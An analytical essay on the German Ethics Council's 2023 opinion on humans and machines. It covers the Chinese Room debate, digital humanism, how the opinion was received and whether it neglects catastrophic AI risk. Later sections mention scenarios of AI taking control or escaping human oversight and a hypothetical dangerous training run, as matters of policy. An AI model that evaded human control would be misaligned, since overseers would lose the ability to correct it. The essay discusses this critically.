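The best-known answer to Searle's stronger version is that understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of person, rule book and notes. The person is only one part of that system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists answer that he might then be running a second mind that has no access to his own. Intuition is a poor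 guide here, because a second mind sounds bizarre, but so does memorising a rule book that would probably have to be vastly larger than any library.

A second answer is to give the program a body. If it had cameras and arms and learned which symbol goes with rice and which with rain, its words would no longer be connected only to other words. Searle thought this would merely send more symbols into the room. The council would probably say something similar, although it puts great weight on the body. It follows the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who distinguished the body as a physical object from the living body that feels and moves. On this account, human memory is an act of interpretation that depends on a person's physical and social situation, and much human skill is know-how that nobody can turn into rules. A robot has a body only as a physical object. To have a living body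 it would have to feel, so the argument from the body again depends on whether a machine can be conscious.

The council also argues that thinking cannot be simulated because it depends on the body. This is hard to reconcile with the council's definition of strong AI, which allows for a "possibly perfect" simulation of human cognition that still lacks a mind. At the end of the chapter, the council also expects software to simulate, and often surpass, more and more human abilities. It would have done better to claim only that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulated storm isn't a storm. Functionalists dispute even this claim, because a simulated calculation is still a calculation and they think minds are more like calculations than storms.

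Nagel's objection is the hardest for functionalists to answer, and some of them deny that anything is left to explain once every function has been explained. David Chalmers agrees with Nagel that a functional description leaves something out, but he thinks any system with the right functional organisation would have experience. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that pass on the same signals. If experience needed biology, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement, while the patient still sincerely reported that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the experience would remain.

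Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thought that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. A chess player who assumes that the computer wants to protect its queen is using the best method available for predicting its moves. The council comes surprisingly close to this view in a footnote, where it says that whether to explain an action by its purpose or by its causes depends on what suits the context, not on truth. The footnote is about people, but the council gives no reason why the choice should become a matter of truth for a chess computer.

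The same difficulty appears in the council's defence of free will. Experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet suggest that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person consciously decides to move. The council answers that talk of neurons and talk of reasons are two levels of language that cannot interfere with each other. But then the fact that a program calculates probabilities cannot show that it has no reasons, because that fact describes the program at the level of neurons, not reasons. The council would need other evidence that the program has no reasons. It offers a little for the language models of 2023, pointing to mistakes that suggest they did not understand their own texts, but such evidence gets weaker as the mistakes become rarer.

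None of this shows that any existing program understands or intends anything. Functionalists can be as sceptical about a particular chatbot as the council is, because they too want to know what goes on inside it. The council has a good case against taking fluent conversation as proof of a mind, but a much weaker case that no program could ever have one.

### Digital humanism

The council's confidence makes more sense in light of Julian Nida-Rümelin's philosophy. In *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), which the opinion cites, he and Nathalie Weidenfeld reject both the idea that human beings are machines and the idea that machines are like human beings. They want people to use digital technology to extend their abilities. This clearly resembles the council's test, and the opinion's footnote on authorship cites Nida-Rümelin's work alongside the council's 2017 opinion on big data.

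In the council's press statements, Nida-Rümelin argued against two views. The first treats the brain as hardware whose every state follows from the one before. The council thinks this would make freedom an illusion and reduce morality and law to instruments for steering behaviour. The second attributes minds to programs, which lets people avoid their own responsibility. These are good reasons to hope that both views are wrong, but a view with unwelcome consequences can still be true. The council's real defence is Strawson's argument that human beings could not stop treating each other as responsible even if they tried. That supports reserving responsibility for people, but it has no bearing on what machines might one day be able to do.

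In his own writings, Nida-Rümelin has also argued that human reasoning cannot be entirely algorithmic, based on theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church. The chapter omits this argument, probably rightly, since many logicians think the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems.

The council also chose humanism as its starting point. It acknowledges that people who study technology have other starting points, including posthumanism and actor-network theory, which treats things as well as people as participants in what happens. It sets these aside because it considers freedom and responsibility inseparable from ethical questions. The council spends little of the chapter trying to persuade readers who start from a different view.

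### "No" or "questionable"?

Buyx asked at the press conference whether there could be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to the human kind, and whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense. Her short answer was "Nein". The council was less certain in writing:

| Where | Claim | Which machines |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference | No intelligence equal to ours, no fully intentional action | All, including future ones |
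| Chapter 3, on reason | AI lacks understanding, intentionality and reference to the world outside language | "At least" those available so far |
| Chapter 3, on responsibility | Treating machines as persons would be inappropriate | Those of the present and foreseeable future |
| Chapter 3, conclusion | It is "questionable" whether a machine could ever lead a coherent life guided by reasons | All, but only as a doubt |
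| Part III, summary | Software has no reason and does not act or decide | No limit given |

The council writes in the main text that the systems it discusses have no genuine understanding, but a footnote adds that its members could not agree whether this applied only to current systems and those of the foreseeable future, or as a matter of principle. So at least some members were unwilling to endorse the "no" that the press heard. Buyx announced that Nida-Rümelin would hint at a longer answer, but his prepared statement contains neither the disagreement nor the word "questionable". He said that the distinguishing features of human intelligence and reason cannot be transferred to machines.

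He also quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that no phenomenon one could observe from outside would ever be the intention itself. If this is enough to show that machines have no intentions, nothing a future machine did could change the answer. But we observe other people from outside too. We credit them with intentions because of what they do and because they are built like us. If the quotation rules out behavior as evidence, only the similarity to us is left. The "foreseeable future" version of the claim is easier to defend, but it is also more likely to become outdated. The council would have to reconsider it as the technology changes, and it does not say what it would look for.

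A mistranslation in paragraph 133 of the English summary makes the German Ethics Council appear to contradict this position. In the English version, the council finds it conceivable that complex systems could "harbour an explicit intention to discriminate". In the German, it says that such intentions could be hidden ("versteckt werden") in complex systems. The intention belongs to a person, perhaps an employer who wants to avoid hiring women and has somebody build that preference into the software.

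### What holds without the disputed steps

Step 6, that responsibility stays with people, doesn't depend on most of the earlier steps, because delegating a task to another agent doesn't by itself free anyone from responsibility. Even if the functionalists are right and a bank's lending program intends to reject an applicant, the bank still chose the program, set its task and profits from its work. A bank that employs a prejudiced loan officer has to answer for how it selected and supervised him, even though he has a mind of his own.

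That would change whether the bank could share the responsibility. Nida-Rümelin said that people can neither hand their responsibility to machines nor share it with them, and the claim about sharing does depend on step 5. For present systems, there is a simpler reason to accept it than any theory of consciousness. Someone who bears responsibility has to answer to a court or to the people he has harmed, make amends, and change his ways because he sees that he was wrong. A lending program owns nothing it could use to compensate the applicant, and punishing it would be pointless. The bank can correct the program, but then the bank is making amends.

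Even so, there may be nobody to blame for some harms. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that keeps learning after its sale may do harm that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, and negligence requires that the harm was foreseeable. The German Ethics Council acknowledges that people often have to act without knowing the consequences, and wants responsibility to cover acting under uncertainty. This points to the best available answer, which is that a company that puts an unpredictable system to work can foresee that it is taking a risk, and should answer for taking it.

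## How the opinion was received in Germany

The first news reports included little of the council's philosophy beyond its slogans. On 20 March 2023, the day of the press conference, the German news agency dpa reported that the council had called for "strict limits" on AI. The report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran as *German Ethics Council*, quoted Buyx as saying that AI must not replace humans and Nida-Rümelin as saying that it cannot replace "human intelligence, responsibility and evaluation".

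The phrase "strict limits" in dpa's first sentence was harsher than the rest of its report. Further down, dpa reported that the council encouraged AI in medicine, where it could make diagnoses more precise and help when there are too few staff, provided that doctors keep their skills and patients their privacy. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) reprints the council's full recommendations on medicine, which add that once studies have proved an AI tool superior, doctors' clinical training should take it up quickly so that as many patients as possible benefit.

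Andrian Kreye of the Süddeutsche Zeitung saw a milder message in the opinion. According to Perlentaucher's *Stichwort Ethikrat*, a collection of press summaries about the council, he thought the essential point was that AI must remain a tool under human control. This matches the council's view that machines do not act, but it leaves out the council's other main worry. As Simon put it when the opinion came out, people develop technologies for particular purposes, but the technologies in turn affect people. The caseworker who approves every recommendation, for example, formally controls her tool, but using it has weakened her judgement.

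Björn Hayer gave the opinion its warmest praise, welcoming it in the Frankfurter Rundschau as the legacy of the Enlightenment. Hayer trusts people far more than machines, and Perlentaucher contrasts him on this point with the columnist Sascha Lobo. He wants AI to extend what people can do, for instance by evaluating large amounts of data, and says that the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan already demanded this. McLuhan supports him only in part. He described technologies as extensions of human beings, but he also thought that each extension numbs the faculty it extends, which is closer to the council's warning about doctors who stop reading images themselves.

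By 4 April the opinion had reached readers abroad. The portal deutschland.de, in *AI* (2023), reported that the council warned against "indiscriminate enthusiasm", and devoted much of its space to social media and search engines. In the article, Nida-Rümelin explained that people should not confuse the public platform the council had in mind with Germany's public broadcasters, because the state would have no significant influence on the platform.

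### Business and the professions

Daniel Abbou of the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, reportedly objected that the opinion gave too little weight to the benefits of AI and ignored economic opportunities, such as easing labour shortages.

In medicine this is only partly fair, since even dpa's short report mentioned that AI could help where staff are scarce. But the council recommends that greater use of AI in health care must not lead to staff cuts. If a hospital with ten vacancies for radiologists buys software that does part of their work and then fills only five, an industry association would call this relief of a shortage, while a trade union might call it a cut. In its recommendation, the council does not say which it is. The council worried that patients would be left with less conversation and more machinery. That can happen either way, but it can also happen because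 there is nobody to talk to them.

The objection that the opinion gives too little weight to what people lose without AI is stronger outside medicine. The opinion has no chapter on work or the economy. Staff shortages also restrict people's options, for example when a family waits months for a decision on its benefits, so a test based on people's options should count what they lose without AI. The council does count this loss for patients when it insists on access to the better tool. In the council's defence, the Bundestag had already had a study commission examine how politicians could support the technology, and had asked the council for something else.

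The auditors' institute IDW, on the other hand, welcomed the council's view of the relationship between humans and AI, according to the PwC Plus headline *IDW begrüßt Auffassung des Deutschen Ethikrats zum Verhältnis von Mensch und KI*. Auditors have an obvious interest in this view, because the council says that a person must always answer for the result, and auditors are paid to check companies' accounts and sign the result. The view may well be right, but auditors would probably have welcomed it either way.

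### What scholars did with the authorship test

Academic authors who cite the opinion have mostly borrowed from it. Grimm, Trost and Zöllner draw on it in *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt*, their volume on robots and AI in everyday life, and call the public debate after ChatGPT "almost breathless". Xu's master's thesis, which also covers software that artists use against image generators, devotes a section to authorship and responsibility in the opinion. The word "authorship" can mislead here because the council uses it in a wider sense than usual. An illustrator whose style a program imitates may lose credit and income as an author in the ordinary sense but keep authorship in the council's sense.

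German physicists adopted the council's test almost word for word. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) reports on a workshop where researchers on the universe and matter (ErUM is the German abbreviation) discussed sustainability and ethics. The paper opens its discussion of AI with the council's question, whether AI enhances or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action, and calls it fundamental. It then covers biased training data, plagiarism, programming assistants and chatbots for the field, and the transparency of AI.

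These are sensible topics, but a group that had never heard of the council would probably have listed them too. The council's question would lead to more specific ones, such as whether a doctoral student who lets an assistant write the code for her analysis can still defend the result when a colleague doubts it. She has gained time and perhaps a better program, but whether she has gained or lost authorship depends on whether she could find a mistake in it.

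The physicists are more confident than the council that bias can be prevented. They write that people can use a "fairness matrix" to examine and prevent bias in the training of AI tools. At the council's hearing, von Luxburg had been more doubtful about technical fixes. A matrix can show that a program makes more mistakes about one group than another, but people still have to decide which differences matter.

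Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most thorough challenge to the ideas behind the opinion. She argues that traditional concepts such as autonomy are increasingly inadequate for AI, and that ethicists repeat the same arguments because they keep applying these concepts. She is criticising philosophical ethics in general rather than the council, but she cites Nida-Rümelin among the philosophers who complain that engineers confuse autonomy with mere automatic behaviour.

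Spiegel thinks much of the trouble comes from words that computer scientists and philosophers use differently. In computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and responds to it, and people set its goals. Philosophers require an agent to have goals of its own and to have deliberated about them. She adds that the German word for agency, *Handlungsfähigkeit*, presupposes reason and free will, which the English word does not. If she is right, anyone who debates the question in German starts with a demanding idea of action, which may be one reason the council found it so natural to say that machines don't act.

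She then uses Dennett's idea that we can treat a computer as having purposes. Dennett thought that a moral agent must have purposes, but that something can have purposes without being a moral agent. She gives infants and complex animals as examples and suggests that an artificial agent could have a similar status. Like the crow that bends a wire, it would be able to act but not responsible for what it does.

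Spiegel also denies that there is an absolute boundary between an autonomous being and an automaton, because software that learns is already more independent than a coffee machine. But there can still be clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary, and she accepts that there is no evidence of an AI that is autonomous in the sense of being responsible. She therefore gives the council no reason to change its verdict on the bank's lending program. She differs on the next step, wanting a new normative theory, and expects that people will have to learn to see AI as a kind of tool or even a "partner" in reorganising society.

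futur iii's essay *Human intelligence and autonomy* objects to companies presenting their systems as "assistants, coaches, teachers, partners". It cites the council's observation that people have always attributed human traits and minds to machines, and treats this as an error. According to the essay, the basic function of these systems is automated control of processes, and the label "artificial intelligence" attracted sponsors more easily than a project to control human behaviour with computers would have. The history of the label doesn't settle what a program can do, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of sales language. A school that buys a "partner" for its pupils might not ask how much of the teacher's work the product replaces.

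Spiegel's other objection concerns conflicts between moral principles. She imagines a robot that can rescue a large group of people or a small one. If the number of lives decides, the robot must go to the large group, but if everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, it cannot choose by numbers alone. Philosophers have not resolved this conflict, so she asks how anyone could program values into a machine. The council's members faced the same conflict over classroom monitoring and did not resolve it either. But the council's call for democratic procedures seems the better answer to Spiegel, because schools and welfare offices must decide what to buy long before philosophers agree on a theory. Her objection still has force as long as the institutions for such procedures are missing.

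### Parliament, ministries and schools

The council wrote the opinion for politicians, but their most direct known use of it was modest. Simon presented it to the Bundestag's health committee in 2023, according to the council's annual report. On 6 July the whole Bundestag debated the EU's planned AI Act. On 7 November the research ministry published an action plan on AI that named eleven fields in particular need of action. The ministry intended to invest 1.6 billion euros and to promote the use of AI in health care and education.

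The annual report lists the debate and the action plan among the year's events but contains no claim that the opinion influenced either. Health and education are two of the council's four fields, but a research ministry could easily have thought of them without an ethics council. Influence would be easier to see in the conditions for funding. For example, if the ministry paid for diagnostic software only in hospitals that also checked whether their doctors were losing their skills, the idea might well have come from the council or from someone who had read its opinion.

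The test is also an awkward basis for legislation. The provisional agreement on the AI Act, reached in December 2023, would ban certain uses, such as social scoring and the manipulation of behaviour, and link transparency duties to levels of risk. Companies can look up which level applies to their product. The council's question about authorship often cannot be answered until the product is in use, because the same program can improve one radiologist's judgement and weaken another's. Legislators could not easily sort products by the answer in advance, but they could require hospitals and public offices to ask the question and publish what they find, which is roughly what the council means when it recommends prompt evaluation.

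The council soon had to update its work on education. According to Simon's (2023) *KI Im Klassenzimmer*, her slides for an online event in December 2023, the council finalised the content of the opinion in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chapter on schools, published in March 2023, therefore offered little help to teachers who suspected that students were using chatbots to write their essays. The council invited outside experts to help fill this gap at the December event, which more than 1,000 people watched. The programme, *KI im Klassenzimmer* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), lists Simon on what the council had said about AI and education, followed by Doris Weßels of the Kiel University of Applied Sciences on what ChatGPT and similar programs can and cannot do.

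Many people therefore wanted to hear about the subject, but their interest is weak evidence that schools changed anything. The opinion's first recommendation on education is that digitalisation is not an end in itself and should be guided by ideas about education, not technological visions. A school ministry can agree with that and still buy almost any software. It would have to do more to meet the council's demand for stricter evaluation of systems that replace more of a teacher's work.

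The opinion has also stayed in public view through Simon, who had served on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission. She introduced it to a general audience on a podcast from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). By 2025 she was a deputy chair of the council. That year, Sommer (2025) interviewed her for a magazine on digital higher education in *Denken bleibt Pflicht* ("Thinking remains compulsory"), introducing her as the speaker of the group that wrote the opinion. They discussed exam formats and why universities should not get caught up in the pursuit of efficiency. These topics naturally extend the opinion's chapter on schools, which covered pupils but not university students.

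### What critics found missing

Thomas Klikauer made the sharpest complaint about an omission, which was that the opinion did not discuss AI-guided weapons. In *Germany’s Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the English-language online magazine Countercurrents, he found this striking for a country that had started two world wars and had just sent tanks to Ukraine. He otherwise summarised the council's work with some sympathy, especially its demand for stronger regulation of platforms and its attention to power.

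He has a point, and von Luxburg had raised the subject at the council's own hearing. The council could reply that it had room for only four fields and chose ones that most people encounter. But weapons would have been a hard case for its test. A soldier who has seconds to approve each target that a program suggests is in the same position as the caseworker reviewing flagged families, but has far less time to check, and a mistake kills people. The council's demand that a person decide and take responsibility would protect nobody unless it also set a minimum time for the decision.

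An essay in Blätter, a political monthly, comes closest to a worry about control. According to the essay, two questions are harder than the one ChatGPT had recommended asking. The first is whether the new technology helps some people to control others better. The hardest is who is actually in charge, people or technology. Here the essay quotes the opinion, in which the council asks whether technical progress follows purposes that people set. That question is about the direction in which technology develops over decades, so a society could lose control in this sense even if no machine ever escaped its operators.

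Three accounts go through the opinion's contents at some length, and they differ a good deal in what they picked out:

| Subject | dpa, in The Star | deutschland.de, in *AI* | Klikauer, in Countercurrents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not replace people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine | Yes | As an example | Yes |
| Schools | No | As an example | Yes |
| Online platforms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public administration | Yes | As an example | Yes |
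| Dependence on technology | No | No | Briefly |
| Weapons | No | No | Yes, as an omission |
| Extinction or loss of control | No | No | No |

All three repeat the slogan about replacement. They hardly mention dependence on technology, although the German Ethics Council's own summary for journalists, *Press release 02/2023* (2023), mentions recommendations to prevent people from becoming dependent on technology or misusing it.

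The shorter and later reactions found also contain no complaint that the council ignored catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence about German opinion as a whole, because there are only about a dozen reactions, none of them from the Frankfurter Allgemeine or Die Zeit, and a critic may well have made the complaint elsewhere. The dates also partly explain its absence. dpa and Kreye wrote before the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause, and the deutschland.de piece appeared eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

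Spiegel wrote more than a year after both, and she did discuss extinction. She thought people overestimated the danger that an armed AI with its own goals could wipe out humanity, and underestimated the loss of privacy, deep fakes and the social consequences of scoring people. She still thought a pause in AI development would be useful, because researchers could use it to find out whether machines can be built to follow ethical and democratic rules from the start.

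## The case that the opinion leaves catastrophic risk out

None of the German reactions to the opinion includes the complaint that the council ignored catastrophic risk, so the case for it has to rest on the council's own text, which offers plenty of support. For example, the council knew of the idea that AI might one day surpass people in every respect and then keep developing itself uncontrolled. It explains this idea in footnote 67, attached to a sentence about terms it does not intend to use.

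### What a word search finds

In chapters 2 and 3, on pages 86 to 163, the council explains where AI came from, how it works and how machines differ from people. This would have been the natural place to introduce the worry. Searching the two chapters for five German words that usually come up in discussions of it, and for Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known, gives this result:

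| Search term | Chapters 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Superintelligenz (superintelligence) | Only the English "Super-Intelligence", on page 117 |
| Singularität (singularity) | On page 117 and in its footnote |
| existenziell (existential) | Nothing |
| Kontrollverlust (loss of control) | Nothing |
| Waffen (weapons) | Nothing |
| Bostrom | Nothing |

Page 117 is where the Deutscher Ethikrat sets the term "Super-Intelligence" aside, after linking it mainly with transhumanism and the singularity.

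A word search is limited evidence that the opinion leaves catastrophic risk out, because a writer can discuss a danger without using its usual name. The council may do this in its remarks on infrastructure and misuse. It also raises the idea of existential harm. The gravest outcome it describes for public administration is an automated process whose results could be existential, but only for the individuals whose cases an office decides one at a time.

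The council's treatment of Alan Turing is stronger evidence of the omission than any missing word. It credits him with seeing early on that computers raised the question of whether machines could match or even surpass human intelligence, then moves on to his test. But in a 1951 lecture, Turing also said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. The worry is therefore about as old as the field, and Turing, whom the council discusses at length, was one of the first to raise it.

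### Four fields of use

The council chose its four fields by looking at how AI is used now and how it will be used in the near future, and both limits exclude catastrophic risk. The focus on use leaves out the laboratories where companies build the most capable models, and the focus on the near future leaves out what those laboratories may build later. None of the council's chapters is about what a company should have to prove before it trains its next model.

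The German Ethics Council does address developers to some extent, listing planning, inventing and developing technology among the things people are responsible for. It also notes that the makers of digital technology mostly work for companies, research institutions or secret services with their own agendas, and that people with different values would build systems with different properties.

In the same chapter, the council describes the theory that technology has a momentum of its own, sustained by competition between companies and between states. This theory could easily lead to the fear that laboratories racing each other will neglect safety, but the council uses it to ask how far people have to adapt to whatever technology arrives. It rejects the theory in its pure form because people do make decisions about technology. But laboratories can decide for themselves and still end up in a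 race if each believes that the others will carry on.

### Superhuman ability without a category

The council's definitions are a bigger obstacle to considering catastrophic risk than its choice of fields. Because it reserves the term "strong AI" for machines with minds, even the most capable machine imaginable could count as broad AI. But the council imagines future broad AI as language programs combined with other mental or physical skills, perhaps inside an advanced robot. It doesn't ask what would happen if such a system were better than people at science, persuasion or writing software. It considers broad AI harmless enough to describe in a few lines and strong AI doubtful, so it doesn't take up the question under either category.

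At the end of chapter 3, the Deutscher Ethikrat forecasts that software will probably surpass more and more human abilities. It then warns readers not to be tempted into attributing personal qualities to software. The warning is reasonable, but it is about what machines are, and the council doesn't discuss there what their growing abilities would mean for people's safety or their power over the machines.

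In its history of the field, the German Ethics Council says philosophers increasingly doubted whether general or strong AI "could – or should – ever become reality". The word "should" could have led to a discussion of danger, but the only work the German text cites at this point is Searle's paper on the Chinese Room, which is about understanding.

The council also makes superintelligence look more exotic than it was by linking it with transhumanism. Its footnote on transhumanism describes people who hope to multiply their intelligence through brain implants or to live on as software copies of themselves. But by 2023 artificial general intelligence was also the declared goal of OpenAI, the company behind the two language programs the council uses as examples, and that goal deserves attention whatever one thinks of transhumanism.

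The council had reasons for thinking that such machines were remote. It points out that artificial neural networks are much simpler than a human brain, and compares the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells with SpiNNaker, a supercomputer from 2018. SpiNNaker has over a million processor cores, each designed to imitate up to 256 nerve cells, which comes to about 0.3 per cent of a brain. This comparison is weak evidence about ability, because SpiNNaker is built to simulate brains and programs like ChatGPT don't run on it. A chess program can beat every human player without anything close to 86 billion nerve cells, as the council's own examples of game-playing software suggest.

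### Hopes and fears

The council's tone also makes the worry easy to dismiss. In its history of AI, the council describes how many early researchers expected machines to equal or surpass human intelligence within a few decades, how disappointment set in by the early 1970s and funders cut their support, and how the cycle repeated in the 1980s. This history is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from it that talk of superhuman machines comes up periodically and then fades.

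The council says that visions of a strong AI regularly shape public debate today and bring both worries and hopes. In its summary, it describes the debate as swinging between excessive hopes and excessive fears. It treats this largely as a problem of unclear terms, since people's views on how likely or desirable strong AI is depend partly on what they mean by it.

Treating hopes and fears as a pair suggests that a sensible person will discount both, even though they can depend on the same assumption. Someone who hopes that AI will cure cancer and someone who fears that it will help terrorists make a virus both assume that it will become very good at biology, so if the hope proves justified, there is more reason for the fear. The failed forecasts of the 1960s are a reason to doubt anyone who predicts a specific year, but they have little bearing on whether a very capable machine would be safe.

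Still, tone is weak evidence, and there is some evidence on the other side. The council says that warnings against uncritical trust in machines should have a place in public debate and are a sign of responsibility, so it wasn't mocking people who worry.

### Testing a training run

A more serious question is whether the council's test would work on the case it left out. Suppose a company spends five months training a general-purpose model on a large share of the text on the internet, then rewards it for solving hard problems in programming and biology. No customer has used the model yet. Some staff fear that it will be able to help a beginner make a dangerous virus, or that it will do things they cannot stop.

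The first step is to name the task that people are handing to the machine. The Deutscher Ethikrat has in mind activities that people used to carry out themselves, and nobody ever had the job of predicting the next word in billions of documents. The best candidate is the programmer's work. At the council's 2017 annual conference, Henning Kagermann of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, said that training with data replaces programming, which saves effort but makes it hard to explain what the system does (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern*, transcript, 2017). So the company has delegated writing the program to a training process, and its engineers can no longer read the rules their product follows. This is a real loss of understanding, but a spam filter that learns from examples involves the same loss, so the first step doesn't distinguish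 the most powerful model in the world from a spam filter.

The council considers whether options grow or shrink for everyone affected, not only users, so someone in Peru who has never heard of the company would count if the virus reached her. During the training run, however, her options stay the same, and only the chance that something terrible will happen to her later changes.

The council would clearly condemn human extinction, because it would end all human authorship. The omission therefore comes from the council's method rather than its values. The method gives nobody a reason to look for the danger while the company could still prevent it.

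The council's "central insight", as it calls it, is that people can determine the right form and extent of delegation only for a particular context, application and group of people. This makes the omission worse, because a general-purpose model in training has no particular application. It will have thousands later, and a hospital or school could assess each one as it came up. Perhaps all of them would pass. But somebody who steals a copy of the model, or who wants the virus, will not submit that use for an assessment of whether it expands human authorship.

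The managers who decide to train a model are responsible for the result, and the engineers are responsible for their part of the work. The Deutscher Ethikrat points out that liability can prevent harm, because someone who expects to pay for damage has a reason to monitor a system more closely or limit what it can do. This works for ordinary accidents, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, and no court would be left to hold it liable after human extinction. An accident that killed a million people would already bankrupt the company, so liability gives it no additional reason to prevent one that would kill a hundred million.

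The council cites a better approach to regulation, the German financial law that restricts automated trading in advance, partly to prevent computers from setting off a crash. But it cites this law only as a rare German example of rules that deal directly with such systems. It could have asked whether other dangerous uses of software need similar rules. For AI companies, such a rule might require them to test a model for dangerous abilities at fixed points during training and to stop if they found any.

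### Warnings in German

The council could have learned of the worry before the American open letters. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) called AI a possible existential risk in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper the Effective Altruism Foundation published more than seven years before the opinion appeared. They reported that many experts thought it plausible that machines far more intelligent than people in every field would exist within the century. They argued that humans dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, that a more intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that only a tiny fraction of possible goals include human ethics.

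Unlike the council, Mannino and colleagues also connected competition to danger, warning of an arms race in which developers sacrifice safety for speed. They recommended international research projects modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They opposed a ban on all risky AI research because they thought it would drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. They also wanted public money for research on preventing harm from AI, a subject they considered badly neglected in politics and science.

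Their most useful idea for the council would have been their argument that people should take a very large possible harm seriously even if it is unlikely. Suppose a training run had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people. On average, that is as bad as killing eight million for certain, which no hospital or ministry would accept. The council discusses uncertain consequences in general, but its test has no step for weighing a small chance of an enormous loss.

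The rule's obvious weakness is that multiplying an invented probability by a large enough number can make almost anything look terrifying. Applying the rule therefore requires some evidence that the probability isn't practically zero. For the long-term risk, the paper's summary relies mainly on expert opinion, which was weak evidence in 2015. That would have been a fair reason for the council to disagree with the paper, but it is a weaker reason to leave the subject out, especially since one of the paper's authors, Thomas Metzinger, was a philosophy professor in Mainz whose work the council cites in chapter 3, on consciousness.

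The council had itself discussed autonomous weapons in one of four parallel forums at its 2017 conference. Steffen Augsberg, a council member, moderated that forum, and the speakers were Bernhard Koch of the Institute for Theology and Peace and Karl Müllner, the head of the German air force. The other forums covered self-driving cars, medical machines and care robots, and the networked home. Of the four subjects, only medicine became one of the four fields in the 2023 opinion.

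In his welcoming speech, Peter Dabrock, who then chaired the council, asked the audience whether, if their child were in the air force, they wouldn't rather have the child steer a drone from the defence ministry's site in Bonn than fly over dangerous territory. He then asked whether armed automated aircraft might lead to an arms spiral and a new kind of threat. According to the council's transcript, he also alluded to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot get rid of the spirits he has summoned, and asked how people could keep control.

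Dabrock meant something milder than the modern worry, although the two sound similar. He feared that people would follow the instructions of machines, or of the data industry behind them, like a herd. This is the gradual loss of authorship that the council described six years later. The arms spiral, by contrast, was a large-scale danger. Having held a forum on the subject was not a good reason to leave it out of the opinion, because a conference makes no recommendations.

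### German voices after 2023

The worry also had supporters in German research after the opinion appeared. Frank Hutter, a professor of machine learning in Freiburg, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems and calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Daniel Privitera, the founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin AI policy non-profit, was the lead writer of the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report treats loss of control as a risk on which experts disagree.

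Both works are about AI in general and neither responds to the council, so they don't make Hutter or Privitera critics of the opinion. Their work shows that people in serious posts in Germany can worry about catastrophic risk, which may reassure readers who think of it as a Californian obsession. It isn't evidence that the council should have agreed with them in March 2023, before either text existed.

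### Did the council have to cover it?

Wolfgang Schäuble had asked the council about the relationship between human and machine, and an opinion on that subject need not survey every risk. The Deutscher Ethikrat also says it wants to work at a different level from existing guidelines and laws, by examining the concepts behind people's understanding of themselves. Its members were better qualified for that than for judging whether a model could help somebody make a virus, so a chapter on that subject might well have been poor.

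The complaint about the four fields has a good answer, because the council presents them as examples and any choice of examples leaves something out. But examples are useful only if readers can apply the same method to cases the council did not discuss. To apply the method to the training run, they would first have to add a way to examine a system's abilities before anyone has decided what to use it for, and a way to weigh unlikely disasters.

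The answer is less convincing for the definitions. Whether people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves is arguably the most important question about the relationship between human and machine. The council could have asked it without settling whether a program can think or predicting when such machines would arrive. It only had to ask what would become of human authorship if, as it forecast, software surpassed more and more human abilities. A page on this would have fitted well after the definition of broad AI.

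## The case that the opinion covers large-scale risk as dependency and misuse

The council considered nationwide disasters. On page 368 of the German text, it warns that a reliable power supply and Internet can make people overlook how much they depend on digital technology. It adds that hacker attacks, severe economic crises and even a collapse of the state are not impossible, and it wants strategies for "digital blackouts".

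Four of the ten overarching topics in the third part of the opinion support the view that it covers large-scale risk. A failure becomes a catastrophe when millions of people depend on something that breaks, have no substitute for it and cannot repair it in time. Many of the precautions are the same whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or a machine that pursues the wrong goal. People need to keep their skills, have alternatives, think about misuse early and be able to intervene. The council recommends all of this, and did not need to forecast superintelligence to do so.

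The council also thought that politicians had at least recognised the need to handle data responsibly, but still fell considerably short in addressing dependence and the resilience of technological infrastructure.

### Lost skills and missing alternatives

The fourth topic is the loss of skills, on which the council cites a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to step in when something unusual happens. That is the hardest part of the job, and the operator now gets little practice for it.

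The Deutscher Ethikrat points out that almost every tool causes people to lose some skill, so the loss is not always a reason to worry. It becomes serious when the activity is critical to society, because nobody can guarantee that the conditions for using the technology, such as a stable power supply, will always hold. If they fail, people may suddenly need the old skill again. As one remedy, the council suggests allowing a technology only where the people concerned regularly practice the skill it replaces. In its recommendation, the council extends this concern from individuals to societies, which should not become overly vulnerable to a temporary failure of their technology.

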